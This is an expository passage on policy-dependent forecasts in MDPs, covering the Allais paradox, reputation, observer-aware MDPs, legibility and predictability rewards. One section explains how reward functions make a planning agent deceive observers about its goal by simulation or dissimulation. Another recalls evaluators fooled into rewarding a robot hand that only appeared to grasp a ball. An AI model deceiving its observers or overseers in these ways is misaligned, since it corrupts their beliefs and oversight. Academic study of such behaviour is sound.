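The penalty is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. A 10% chance of the back door gives a penalty of 0.36, whereas a penalty proportional to that chance would be 0.2. The online essay *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* describes the same pattern in everyday choices, arguing that uncertainty causes a loss because information has value, and that this loss is not proportional to the amount of uncertainty.

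The penalty violates the Independence axiom. The front and back doors are equally good, so they should remain equally good when the company mixes each of them half and half with the back door. But mixing the front door with the back door gives the fair coin, worth 9, while mixing the back door with itself gives the back door for certain, worth 10. There is no violation if she typed q = 0.5 into the app, because the front door, the back door and the coin are then all worth 9.

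The economist Mark Machina gave a well-known example involving disappointment. Somebody may prefer a trip abroad to a film about the same place, and the film to an evening at home without it. If she has a 99.9% chance of winning the trip, Independence requires her to prefer the film as the consolation prize. But she might prefer the quiet evening, because she couldn't bear to watch the film after just missing the trip. Not everybody would feel this way, but it is not unreasonable. She both chooses the lottery and makes the forecast, and any change in the odds changes what she expects.

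Utility can also depend on when the resident learns the result. Suppose the company tosses the coin the night before and tells her which door the robot will use. She is then certain and correct every day, so utility is 10 instead of 9, although the robot still uses each door half the time. The two arrangements have the same occupancy measure but different returns, which cannot happen in an ordinary MDP. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. A resident who hears the result of one draw before the other violates this assumption.

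Curves like this are common. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each action by its reward, and if the reward also depends on that probability, the product usually contains the probability squared. The squared terms cancel in the gate example only because an open gate is worth 10 however the robot drives. They don't cancel for the resident who plans her day around a morning or afternoon parcel. If her forecast matches the policy, the expected utility of coming in the morning with probability p is 8 − 10p + 12p². Always coming in the morning is worth 10 and always coming in the afternoon is worth 8, but deciding by a fair coin flip is worth only 6.

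The curve can also bend the other way. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and action b gives ½ + εθ, where θ is the probability of choosing a and ε is a small positive number. The average reward is ½ + εθ − 2εθ², which is highest at θ = ¼, so the best policy randomises even though a's reward is never higher than b's.

The forecast rule alone can produce a curve, even if utility is linear in q. Cooper and colleagues use the term "dependence function" for the function that maps an agent's policy to the behaviour of whatever depends on it. In one of their examples, this function is equivalent to running three simulations of the agent and usually copying the majority. Suppose the resident runs the robot's program three times and leaves the gate open if at least two of the copies drive carefully. The gate is then open with probability 3p² − 2p³. A robot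 that is careful 91% of the time earns about 10.2, slightly more than one that is always careful, because an occasional fast run rarely changes the majority.

### Describing the outcome differently

One response is that Independence fails only because the outcomes are described incompletely. On this view, a parcel the resident expected at the front door and one she didn't expect are different outcomes, so the modeller should describe them separately. Philosophers have debated this strategy for decades, mostly in connection with a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

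The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the paradox with 100 tickets. In the first choice, option 1 pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. Option 2 pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people choose the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. This combination violates independence, because the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice and so shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

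A common explanation is that people would regret winning nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. If we describe the outcome as "nothing, plus regret", the choices no longer violate the axiom. But according to the entry, redescribing outcomes this way could make almost any preferences satisfy the axioms, which would then rule out almost nothing.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, test the strategy of redescribing outcomes by using existing theories of regret and disappointment to work out the new descriptions. For the Allais paradox, they find that the new descriptions either preserve the threatened axiom or reproduce the choices Allais had in mind, but never both. They have more success with a paradox about unknown probabilities, where they redescribe the states of the world as well as the outcomes. They conclude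 that the strategy should revise the whole decision problem.

The worry about empty axioms is less serious for an engineer than for a philosopher, because the engineer isn't trying to prove that anybody is rational. A morning wasted waiting for a parcel is a real loss, and the company can ask residents about it. Describing the outcome as "front door, when she gave it probability q" is a sensible way to record that loss.

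But a better description of the outcomes isn't enough to determine what the robot should do when the forecast depends on its policy. The theorem requires preferences over every mixture of the possible outcomes, and some of these mixtures can't occur. One is an equal mixture of "front door, when she was certain of it" and "back door, when she was certain of it". If she knows only the robot's probabilities, no policy can produce this mixture, because a robot that uses both doors equally often leaves her uncertain. Independence holds for the new outcomes, but it no longer constrains preferences about the fair coin, since the coin leads to different outcomes from either door alone. To evaluate the coin, the modeller still has to know how q responds to the policy.

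### Putting the forecast into the state

One could similarly object that the modeller can always restore the Markov property by adding the forecast to the state, since this worked for the flats that the robot had served.

Adding the forecast to the state works for many forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (2025) studies a learner that receives imperfect predictions of how its environment will change. The paper adds the current prediction to the state and proves that a Bellman equation still holds and has a single solution. The proof uses the fact that the learner's actions don't affect the probabilities of the next prediction. The model would still be an MDP if those probabilities depended on the current state and action, as they do when the resident computes her forecast from past deliveries.

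For the gate, the modeller could add a start state in which the resident forms her forecast, followed by one state for each value of q. The rewards in these later states are correct, since careful driving is worth 10q and fast driving 10q + 5. But the probability of moving from the start state to q = 1 has to be 1 if the robot always drives carefully and 0 if it always drives fast. The transition table can hold only one of these numbers, because the robot hasn't yet done anything that could distinguish the two cases.

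If the company fills in this entry from its logs, the calculation looks sound but gives the wrong answer. If the robot has driven carefully 60% of the time, q is 0.6 in the logs. Value iteration correctly finds that fast driving is best in that state and predicts a utility of 11. But when the company installs the new policy, the resident reads the program, q falls to 0, and the robot gets a utility of 5, compared with 5 + 5 × 0.6 = 8 under its old policy.

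Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, distinguishes exact reductions from resemblances. A reduction is exact if a theorem shows how to translate one model into another so that every policy keeps its value and the best solutions stay the same. Adding a record of served flats meets this standard, but adding q = 0.6 does not, because it preserves the value of only those policies that produce q = 0.6. Similarly, Garrido-Merchán says that other agents can be treated as part of the environment while their policies are fixed, but not while those policies are changing.

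A cleverer way to enlarge the problem is to model how the resident makes her forecast. Suppose she runs a copy of the robot's program once and leaves the gate open if the copy drives carefully. The modeller can treat the copy's run as an earlier step in the problem. The copy's action then determines whether the gate is open, the real robot's action determines whether it saves time by driving fast, and all the transition probabilities are fixed.

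But the robot can't tell whether it is the copy or the real robot, so it has to use the same probabilities in both steps. An ordinary algorithm would choose careful driving for the copy and fast driving for the real robot. This plan would be worth 15, but the program cannot carry it out. The belief states of a POMDP don't help either, because updating them requires the robot to remember its past actions, and the real robot has no memory of running as the copy.

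Cooper and colleagues study what happens if the agent reasons about which of the two it is. If the robot thinks it is equally likely to be either, careful driving gains 0.5 × 10 through the gate and loses 0.5 × 5 in speed. The net gain is 2.5, so even causal reasoning recommends the policy that is best in advance. But when the number of copies depends on chance, philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should assign to being a copy. And an exact model built from copies exists only if the dependence function is a certain kind of polynomial. Cooper and colleagues can approximate any continuous function this way, but they show that for some discontinuous functions, no reasonable beliefs of this kind always allow causal reasoning to recommend the best policy.

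### Treating each policy as one action

The modeller can always enlarge the model in a way that works formally, by making the choice of a whole policy the robot's first and only action. The resident's forecast then depends on an action that the robot has already taken, so the transition probabilities are fixed again. In the gate example, the action "always drive carefully" earns 10 and "always drive fast" earns 5, so the robot correctly chooses the first. The robot must then keep to this choice, because once the gate is open it would gain 5 by switching to fast driving.

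The modeller can then no longer calculate the answer step by step and has to search over whole policies instead. With 10 states and 2 actions, each sweep of value iteration evaluates 20 state-action pairs, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. With 30 states there are 60 pairs but more than a billion policies. If the best policy might randomise, the modeller also has to consider probabilities between 0 and 1. Even if these are limited to multiples of 10%, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, policies for 10 states.

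Learning slows down for the same reason. Q-learning can use one charge in Low to improve its estimate for every policy that charges there. When each policy is a separate action, a run provides information only about the policy that produced it, unless the learner also assumes something about how similar policies compare.

Some learners assign values directly to policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually shows that these learners come to choose the policy with the highest expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also argues for evaluating policies more directly when the environment depends on them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but their implementation handles only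 problems without states. In those problems, a policy is just a probability for each action, so there is no step-by-step calculation to give up.

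## Forecasts the user forms from what the system has done

Suppose the resident with the gate has never seen the robot's program and judges the robot only by how it drives. After each delivery she moves her forecast halfway towards what she has just seen:

new q = 0.5 × q + 0.5 if the robot drove carefully

new q = 0.5 × q if it drove fast.

If q is 0.6, a careful delivery raises it to 0.8 and a fast one lowers it to 0.3. The user still leaves the gate open with probability q, so at each delivery careful driving is worth 10q and fast driving 10q + 5. The next q depends only on the present q and the robot's action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with q as its state. The modeller can fill in the whole transition table, which was impossible when the user read the program.

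### What a good record is worth

Driving carefully costs the robot 5 now. It also makes q higher by 0.5 at the next delivery than fast driving would have done, and this is worth 5. The difference in q then halves with every further delivery, so the later gains are 2.5, 1.25 and so on. With discounting, they add up to

5γ + 2.5γ² + 1.25γ³ + ⋯ = 5γ / (1 − 0.5γ).

With γ = 0.9 the gain is 8.18, so each careful delivery leaves the robot 3.18 better off after subtracting the 5 it gives up by driving carefully. The gain is exactly 5 when γ is 2/3, so a robot with a lower γ should always drive fast. The comparison doesn't depend on the current q or on what the robot does later, so the same action is best in every state.

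A robot that starts with a bad reputation has to wait for its reward. The table starts at q = 0 and uses γ = 0.9.

| Delivery | q if always careful | Reward if always careful | Reward if always fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | 9.375 | 5 |

After four deliveries, the careful robot's discounted total is slightly behind, at 16.95 against 17.20. After five, it is ahead, at 23.1 against 20.5. A company that tried careful driving for only four deliveries would wrongly conclude that it isn't worthwhile.

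Bellman's equation works here, although it failed when the forecast followed the policy. Its solution is V∗(q) = 81.8 + 18.2q, and careful driving beats fast driving by 3.18 in every state. Because today's q is already settled when the robot acts, expected utility is again linear in the probability of each action, so some deterministic policy is best. This holds even in the example of the parcel at the front or back door, if the resident forecasts from past deliveries.

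Careful driving improves the robot's reputation, which benefits it only on later deliveries, so enough deliveries must remain for it to be worthwhile. If the company will withdraw the robot on a known date, the robot should drive fast on its last two deliveries. Careful driving on the last delivery brings no later gain, and on the second to last it brings a gain of 4.5, which is less than the robot loses by driving carefully. On the third to last, the gain is 4.5 + 2.025 = 6.525, which exceeds that loss, so careful driving is worthwhile there and on every earlier delivery.

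### Observer-aware MDPs

The resident's rule tracks one habit with a single number. People usually form richer beliefs, for example about where a robot is going or whether it has noticed them. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) introduces a general model for such cases, the observer-aware MDP. In one of its examples, a driverless car approaching a crosswalk could save time by braking late. But a pedestrian who sees it coming at speed may feel unsafe, so a car that takes her view into account brakes earlier.

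An observer-aware MDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and start state of an ordinary MDP, plus three further parts:

- a set Θ of types, which are the possible goals, intentions or abilities that the observer thinks the agent might have
- a belief function B, which takes the history so far and returns a probability for each type
- a reward R(s, a, b), which depends on the observer's belief b as well as on the state and action.

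The belief function B is the designer's model of the observer. The car plans as though B were correct, although nobody measures what the pedestrian actually believes.

An observer can forecast what a system will do by combining her beliefs about its type with her beliefs about how each type acts. Suppose the resident is 70% sure that the robot is a cautious type, which drives carefully nine times in ten, and 30% sure that it is a hasty type, which drives carefully one time in ten. Her forecast of careful driving is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The halving rule also fits the definition if the types are "always careful" and "always fast" and q is the belief in the first, because B can be any function of the history.

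The belief affects the reward but not the transitions. If a closed gate made the robot take another street, its next position would depend on q. The problem would then fall outside Miura and Zilberstein's definition, though it would still be an ordinary MDP with q in the state.

### Inferring a goal from actions

With no restriction on B, the designer might have to specify a separate belief for every possible history. Miura and Zilberstein therefore concentrate on an observer who updates by Bayes' rule. After seeing action a in state s and the move to s′, she multiplies her belief in each type by the probability that this type would have produced what she saw, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

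new b(θ) ∝ T(s, a, s′) × π̂(a given s, θ) × b(θ).

The hat on π̂ marks it as the observer's idea of the policy, which may differ from the real one. To obtain it, the designer solves an ordinary MDP for each type and puts the resulting values into the softmax rule:

π̂(a given s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q∗(s, a given θ)).

This is the rule learning robots use for exploration, with β in place of 1/τ. Here it describes an observer who expects the agent to choose good actions more often than bad ones but to make some mistakes. A high β means she expects few mistakes. The rule comes from the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. In 2009 they found that the probabilities calculated from it correlated well with people's ratings of an agent's possible goals.

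Their maze, which Miura and Zilberstein reuse, has two possible goals, A and B. An agent can stay where it is or move in any of eight directions, and it loses reward in proportion to the distance it travels. At the start, with β = 1, the observer gives a step south probability 0.08 if the agent is heading for A and 0.05 if it is heading for B. If she initially thought the two goals equally likely and could see which action the agent chose, a step south would raise her belief in A to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05), or about 62%.

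The agent is unlikely to choose south under either goal, but only the ratio of 8 to 5 affects the comparison between A and B. Three observations in a row with this ratio would raise her belief in A to about 80%. In the version that Miura and Zilberstein solved, the observer sees only where the agent ends up. The agent veers to one side or the other 30% of the time, so she has to average over the actions it may have attempted.

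### Legible, explicable and deceptive behaviour

The belief update stays the same whatever the agent is trying to do. A designer needs to change only the reward to make the agent reveal its goal, conform to expectations or mislead.

Legible behaviour reveals the agent's goal to an observer. The reward can be the negative of the distance between the observer's belief and certainty in the true goal. In the maze, an agent heading for A detours south because this shows that it isn't going to B.

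Explicable behaviour conforms to what the observer expects. To encourage it, the designer adds a type that acts at random and penalises the agent for any belief the observer places in that type. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, interpret the random type as the hypothesis that the agent is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. This type gives every behaviour the same small probability, so the observer's belief in it rises whenever the agent does something that all the other types would rarely do.

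An agent can deceive an observer by simulation or dissimulation. When it simulates, it is rewarded for the observer's belief that it has a false goal. When it dissimulates, it is rewarded for the observer's uncertainty about its goal, which the designer can measure by the entropy of the observer's belief. An agent rewarded only for this uncertainty could hide its goal by doing nothing, so the designer also has to reward progress on the task.

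The table shows how each reward changes with the step south when the true goal is A. The first three rows start from equal belief in A and B. The last row starts with a 45% belief in each goal and a 10% belief that the agent moves at random, choosing each of its nine actions equally often.

| Behaviour | Reward | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Minus the distance from certainty in A | −0.71 | −0.54 |
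| Simulating goal B | Belief in B | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Dissimulating | Entropy of the belief, in bits | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Explicable | Minus the belief in the random type | −0.10 | −0.16 |

The detour that makes the goal clearer also makes the agent look more erratic, because a random agent would step south with probability 1/9, more often than an agent with either goal would. Miura and Zilberstein found the same conflict in their maze. When they combined the two rewards, the agent made a smaller detour.

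In a second test domain, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The efficient first move is to take S off the pile, which both words require. A legible agent whose goal is ARMS first puts R on A, even though this creates more work later, because the move would be wasteful for RAMS. The same framework can also lead an agent to demonstrate an ability. If the observer doubts that the agent can handle the oddly shaped R block, the agent picks it up and puts it down again. Without some reward for looking sensible, it might keep repeating this demonstration.

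Agents can also communicate directly, as when a driver waves a pedestrian across. In B, the wave can be one more action that shifts the belief. Miura and Zilberstein later planned messages and actions together in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*. Rewards for making the next action easy to predict also fit the framework, but they raise other problems.

### When the observer knows she is being influenced

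Most research on goal inference assumes that the agent doesn't know it is being watched, so the observer treats each step as a noisy attempt to reach some goal. This assumption is false for every agent in the table, and when the agent is deceptive, relying on it can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal.

Miura and Zilberstein describe an agent that wants to reach X and walks towards Y to mislead the observer. An observer who knows the agent is trying to mislead her may take the walk towards Y as a sign that it wants X. The framework can represent this by including her suspicion in B. But an agent facing this new B might do better to walk straight to X, and a still more suspicious observer would expect that too. The designer can build any fixed number of these steps into B. But B takes only the history as input, so it cannot represent an observer who works out the agent's strategy from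 its program and whose belief changes as soon as the program does.

Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the regress by assuming that the person has expectations about what the agent wants and can do, but doesn't expect it to adapt its behaviour to her beliefs. This assumption is more reasonable for a legible robot than for a deceptive one, because a resident who realises that the robot took a wide turn for her benefit still draws the right conclusion, while a feint fails once she recognises it.

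*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, a 2026 paper on planning motion in front of friendly and hostile observers, uses a fixed model of each observer. It acknowledges this as a limitation and points out that an observer who sees the same deceptive motion repeatedly may learn to recognise it. If she learns only from past runs, the modeller can in principle repair the model by carrying her memory over from one run to the next.

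### How the model differs from its neighbours

In an observer-aware MDP, the robot knows the whole state, including its own goal, and tracks what an observer believes, whereas the beliefs in a POMDP are the robot's own.

Algorithms for POMDPs don't carry over, because most of them rely on the expected reward being linear in the belief. If a robot thinks its battery is equally likely to be full or empty, its expected reward is the average of the rewards in those two cases. But when an agent cares about what an observer believes, its reward can be any function of that belief. For example, a dissimulating agent gets a reward of 0 if the observer is sure of A or sure of B, and 1 if the observer is evenly split between them. Miura and Zilberstein show that neither model is a special case of the other.

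At the opposite extreme, a designer could treat the observer as a second agent with her own choices. The most general model that Miura and Zilberstein consider is the interactive POMDP, in which each agent holds beliefs about the physical state and about the other agent's way of thinking. They prove that it reduces to an observer-aware MDP under five assumptions:

1. The observer is passive and takes no actions of her own.
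2. The agent knows how she interprets what she sees.
3. She sees every state and action.
4. The agent sees every state.
5. The reward depends on her only through her belief.

The first assumption looks false in most of the interesting cases, since the pedestrian crosses the road and the resident opens a gate. The resident's response is a fixed function of q, so the modeller can include its effect in the reward. Miura and Zilberstein acknowledge that pedestrians react to cars, but treat the pedestrian as walking on regardless, since at a crosswalk the car has to adapt to her. Under this simplification, an observer-aware agent is rewarded for being understood even if nobody uses the information, so it may take a detour to send a signal that helps nobody. An agent in a full multi-agent model can work out that the signal wouldn't help and skip the detour.

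### What it costs to find the best policy

If the observer updates by Bayes' rule, her next belief depends only on her present belief and the latest step. The pair (s, b) then works as a state, and a Bellman equation holds for these pairs, but the number of pairs can be very large. Even with the simple halving rule, each sequence of careful and fast deliveries leads to a different q, so q has more than a million possible values after 20 deliveries. This is not a problem in the gate example because V∗ is a straight line in q, but in general V∗ does not have such a simple shape.

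Miura and Zilberstein prove that, with a Bayesian observer, deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected return within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is among the hardest a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

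The proof uses the observer's belief as a memory. During a run, n yes-or-no variables are set one at a time, some by the agent and some by chance. The observer considers one possible type of agent for each variable. Setting a variable to "no" requires a move that the matching type would never make, so the observer's belief in that type drops to zero and stays there. At the end, the zeros record every setting, and the agent earns 1 only if the settings make a given logical formula true. The problem has only about 2n physical states but 2ⁿ possible patterns of belief. A fast algorithm for observer-aware MDPs would therefore decide whether the agent can always make such a formula true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

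Searching only for simple policies, which choose actions based on the physical state and ignore the belief, is still NP-hard, even if the environment is deterministic. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Researchers believe the full interactive POMDP is even harder and takes doubly exponential time to solve.

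These results cover the worst case, and typical problems may be easier. Miura and Zilberstein tried two methods on the maze, the blocks and a car at a crosswalk. One of them, AO∗, is an exact method that builds a graph of possible futures from the start state. With a limit of an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, it failed on the legible maze and on a version of the crosswalk problem in which the car has to show that it has noticed a pedestrian. It did better on the blocks, where it could rule out much of the search space early.

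The other method was UCT, the sampling search that also suits an MDP with too many states to sweep. Each point in its tree has a known history, so the program can calculate the observer's belief there and the resulting reward. Miura and Zilberstein completed simulated runs beyond the edge of the tree with the best policy for the underlying task, which ignores the observer. UCT improved on this policy in every problem except one maze problem, where the direct route was already as explicable as possible. Under the most legible policy in the crosswalk problem, the car starts braking at once and continues until it stops. The reported times exclude the time spent solving an MDP for every type beforehand.

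*Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents methods with theoretical guarantees that replace the continuous range of beliefs with a regular grid. With two types and steps of 10%, the grid has 11 points, so a robot with 2,048 physical states has 22,528 combinations of state and belief. A new belief will usually fall between grid points (from q = 0.3, a careful delivery leads to 0.65), so the program approximates its value from the values of nearby points. Grid-VI runs value iteration over the whole grid. Grid-RTDP concentrates its updates on promising states, and if stopped early it gives results comparable to those of the existing method, which has no guarantees. A grid suits problems with few types, since steps of 10% require 66 points for three types and 92,378 for ten.

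### When the observer sees only part of what happens

The resident may see the robot only when it passes her window. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. The agent still knows the whole state and what the observer has seen. The observer has to estimate both the agent's location and its goal, and she derives both estimates from her belief about the state. What she is trying to guess may also change during the run, for example if the robot receives a new destination.

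The pair of the true state and the user's belief about it is again the state of an ordinary MDP, and the problem is still PSPACE-complete. To solve it, Lepers and colleagues adapted a POMDP method that keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each state-belief pair it reaches, and explores until the bounds for the starting pair are close. The value can jump between neighbouring beliefs, so the solver can't use the bounds for one belief to estimate those for the next.

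In one of their mazes, the observer can see only a single row of cells. An agent heading for the left-hand goal goes to the leftmost visible cell, then steps out of sight and returns several times before moving on, because each appearance strengthens the observer's belief that it is heading for that goal. When the observer notices the agent only half of the time it is in view, the agent takes a longer route with more visible cells. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, a study of robot waiters, likewise places the informative movements where a particular diner can see them.

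The gains in the maze are moderate. On a scale that combines the observer's error with a small penalty per move, the agent heading left scored −3.59, compared with −4.12 for an agent that took the shortest route and ignored her. Lepers and colleagues also compare the left-heading agent with a policy that sometimes makes random mistakes. That policy scored −6.76, but much of the gap comes from the mistakes.

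### When the model of the user's beliefs is wrong

All of these scores depend on the assumption that the observer thinks exactly as B describes. A person who watches a robot step in and out of view five times might conclude that it is broken. Planning makes errors in B worse, as it does with errors in the model of the town, because the program tends to select histories that B wrongly rates highly. Errors in B can also be harder to detect, because the robot may never observe the resident's belief, whereas it would discover a wall missing from its model of the town when it tried to drive through it.

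The gate example shows how much a mistake can cost. Let w be the weight that the resident gives to the latest delivery, so far 0.5. The later gain from one careful delivery is then

10wγ / (1 − (1 − w)γ).

With γ = 0.9, this exceeds 5 only if w is more than 1/9. Suppose the company assumes that w is 0.5 and chooses careful driving, but she changes her mind slowly and w is actually 0.1. Each careful delivery then earns 4.74 and costs 5, and the company loses 2.6 over an endless run. If it assumes that w is 0.1 when it is actually 0.5, it chooses fast driving and gives up 31.8. The company should therefore have the robot drive carefully unless it is very confident that she learns slowly.

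Misunderstanding how the observer sees the task is a worse error than getting one number wrong. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that a robot's plan has to be legible within the observer's model of the robot, which can differ from both the robot's own model and the observer's knowledge of the world. For example, the robot may know that a street is closed while the resident assumes the robot doesn't know. She may then mistake its sensible detour for a trip to another customer. If the two models differ too much, a plan that is clear by the robot's calculations can be unclear to her, and the robot may have to explain itself. Persiani and Hellström exclude such cases by assuming that every plan in the robot's model has exactly one valid description in the observer's. Deception research had paid even less attention to the problem.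 *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of interpretable behaviour, found almost no work on hiding goals that allowed the agent's and the observer's models to differ.

The list of types can also be incomplete. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. If the robot takes a route that makes no sense for mail and little sense for coffee, a model with only those two types raises the belief in coffee to 100%, and a planner would rate the route as perfectly legible. If the model includes the "something else" type, much of the belief may go to that type instead. Adding it is an easy precaution, but the planner can then infer only that the manager is puzzled, not what she will believe next.

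Similar errors affect people who train AI systems by rating their behaviour. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand held the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Someone who knew what the evaluators believed could have treated their approval as a reward for grasping. But an exact Bayesian model would require people to hold probabilities over whole sequences of states. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people do this, or that a designer could write those probabilities down.

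They propose a weaker requirement called covering. A belief model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. Under a further condition, a designer can use it in place of the true model to infer what people want from their ratings. The result is encouraging but doesn't transfer directly to the gate. A designer inferring the evaluators' values can tolerate a model that allows extra combinations, but a robot choosing how to drive needs to know which forecast the resident will actually have.

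The company can at least test its model of her by checking how often she leaves the gate open. On days when the model gives q = 0.75, she should leave it open about three times in four. If she leaves it open only half the time, the company can re-estimate w or look for something she notices that the model omits, such as noise or the state of her flower beds. But if she starts treating the gate differently as soon as the company installs a new program, before any delivery, her forecast depends on the policy itself, and no function of past deliveries will predict it.

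## Rewarding a system for being predictable

The resident with the gate acted on her forecast, and the robot gained or lost depending on what she did. In many other cases, the user benefits from the forecast being right. A pedestrian who correctly predicts where the robot will turn can step out of its way, and a customer who knows what hour to expect it can plan her morning. A designer can therefore reward the system whenever a user's forecast comes true, but must first decide what the user is forecasting and what counts as a correct forecast.

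### Definitions of predictability

Suppose the robot has to reach a point four blocks east and four blocks south of the depot. The shortest routes take 8 steps, four east and four south in any order, so there are 70 of them. The robot can also take an alley that leads all the way to the destination. This takes 10 steps, and the robot cannot turn round once inside.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) assume that people who know a robot's goal expect it to move efficiently. They therefore define a trajectory's predictability as its value, meaning the negative of its cost. Their experiments supported the claim that predictable motion can conflict with legible motion, which reveals the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa later developed methods for planning either kind of motion and tested them on novice users.

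By this measure, all 70 shortest routes are equally predictable and the alley is less predictable. But an observer who knows only the destination has a 1 in 70 chance of guessing which shortest route the robot will take. In an MDP, maximising this measure gives the policy that is already best for the task, so the designer gains nothing by adding it.

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, let the observer watch the first t actions and ask how well she can guess the rest. Their measure, t-predictability, is

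P(remaining actions given the start, the goal and the first t actions).

They assume she applies the softmax rule to the costs of complete plans, so lower-cost plans are more likely. After one step east, 35 shortest completions remain, and the robot's actual route has a probability of at most 1/35. After one step into the alley, only one completion remains, and its probability is 1. The 2024 book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* uses a similar score, which is higher when fewer completions are possible.

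The cost of the first t actions cancels out of this probability, because every plan the observer is still considering begins with them. A planner that maximises t-predictability therefore ignores how wasteful the opening moves are. Fisac and colleagues showed 200 people online a robot that had to visit five or six targets, and asked them to predict the order in which it would visit the rest. The model's predictions of people's accuracy correlated strongly with their actual accuracy (r = 0.87). But when people saw two moves, they did not prefer the robot that had planned for two to the one that had planned for one, and some found its opening moves confusing or frustrating.

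In a second experiment, 14 people steered a toy robot to jam sensors before a larger robot reached them. The participants succeeded more often when the larger robot chose its first target to make the rest of its route easy to predict than when it took the shortest path, and 12 of them preferred working with the more predictable robot.

In both experiments, the robot's actions had deterministic outcomes. If a van may block a street, nobody can predict the rest of the route with certainty, however sensible the robot is. A measure based on single steps works better when outcomes depend on chance. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) includes an early version, the share of a plan's actions at which the observer correctly guesses the next task.

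### Turning next-step guesses into an ordinary MDP

Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, minimise the expected number of wrong guesses about the system's next action. They build the MDP in four steps:

1. Write down the MDP that the user has in mind. It has the system's actual states, actions and transition probabilities, and a reward for the task she thinks it is doing.
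2. Solve her MDP and list the best actions in each state.
3. Assume that she guesses one of these at random. If two actions tie for best, each has a guess probability of 0.5, and every other action has 0.
4. Give the system a reward of g(a given s) − 1 for taking action a in state s, where g is the guess probability, and solve the resulting MDP.

The reward is 0 for an action she is sure to guess, −0.5 for one of two actions she is equally likely to guess, and −1 for an action she would never guess. Without discounting, the value of a state is minus the expected number of wrong guesses from that state on. Here are the results for the robot's trip across town.

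| Route | Steps | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random between shortest moves | 8 | 2.9 |
| Four blocks east, then four south | 8 | 2 |
| The alley | 10 | 1 |

On the second route, the user has a 50% chance of being wrong at each of the first four corners. After that, only southward moves make sense, so she is always right. A robot that picks at random tends to stay in the middle of the grid, where both directions remain open for longer. Entering the alley is certain to surprise her, but she will predict every move after that correctly.

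The modeller finishes the table of the user's guesses before choosing the system's policy, so changing the policy doesn't change the guesses in any state. All the rewards in this MDP therefore depend only on the current state and action. This means that Bellman's equation holds and some deterministic policy is optimal. Finding one takes about as much computation as solving two ordinary MDPs, far less than observer-aware MDPs require in general. But if the user could read the system's program, every new policy would change the table, and the problem would no longer reduce to ordinary MDPs.

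The fixed table also has a less obvious effect: the system gets no credit for consistency. At a corner with two tied moves, the expected loss is 0.5 whether the robot always goes east or tosses a coin every day. A real user would soon notice that it always goes east. (At the two doors, where the resident's forecast followed the policy, choosing by coin toss did reduce utility.)

### The maze experiment

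Lepers and colleagues tested the method on 20 people and excluded one from the analysis because their responses were unusually slow. Each person watched a robot cross seven mazes made of corridors and open rooms, and pressed an arrow key at each step to guess its next move. The robot then moved according to its policy, regardless of the guess.

Each participant saw three policies. The first chose at random among the optimal moves. The second also took a shortest path, but broke ties with a fixed order of preference, such as right before down. The third minimised wrong guesses in the MDP just described. The table gives totals for the seven mazes and the average response time per step.

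| Policy | Wrong guesses, according to the model | Wrong guesses, measured | Response time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random among optimal moves | 28.5 | 30.5 | 499 ms | 189 |
| Consistent order of preference | 24.0 | 16.4 | 400 ms | 189 |
| Predictable | 13.8 | 9.7 | 335 ms | 192 |

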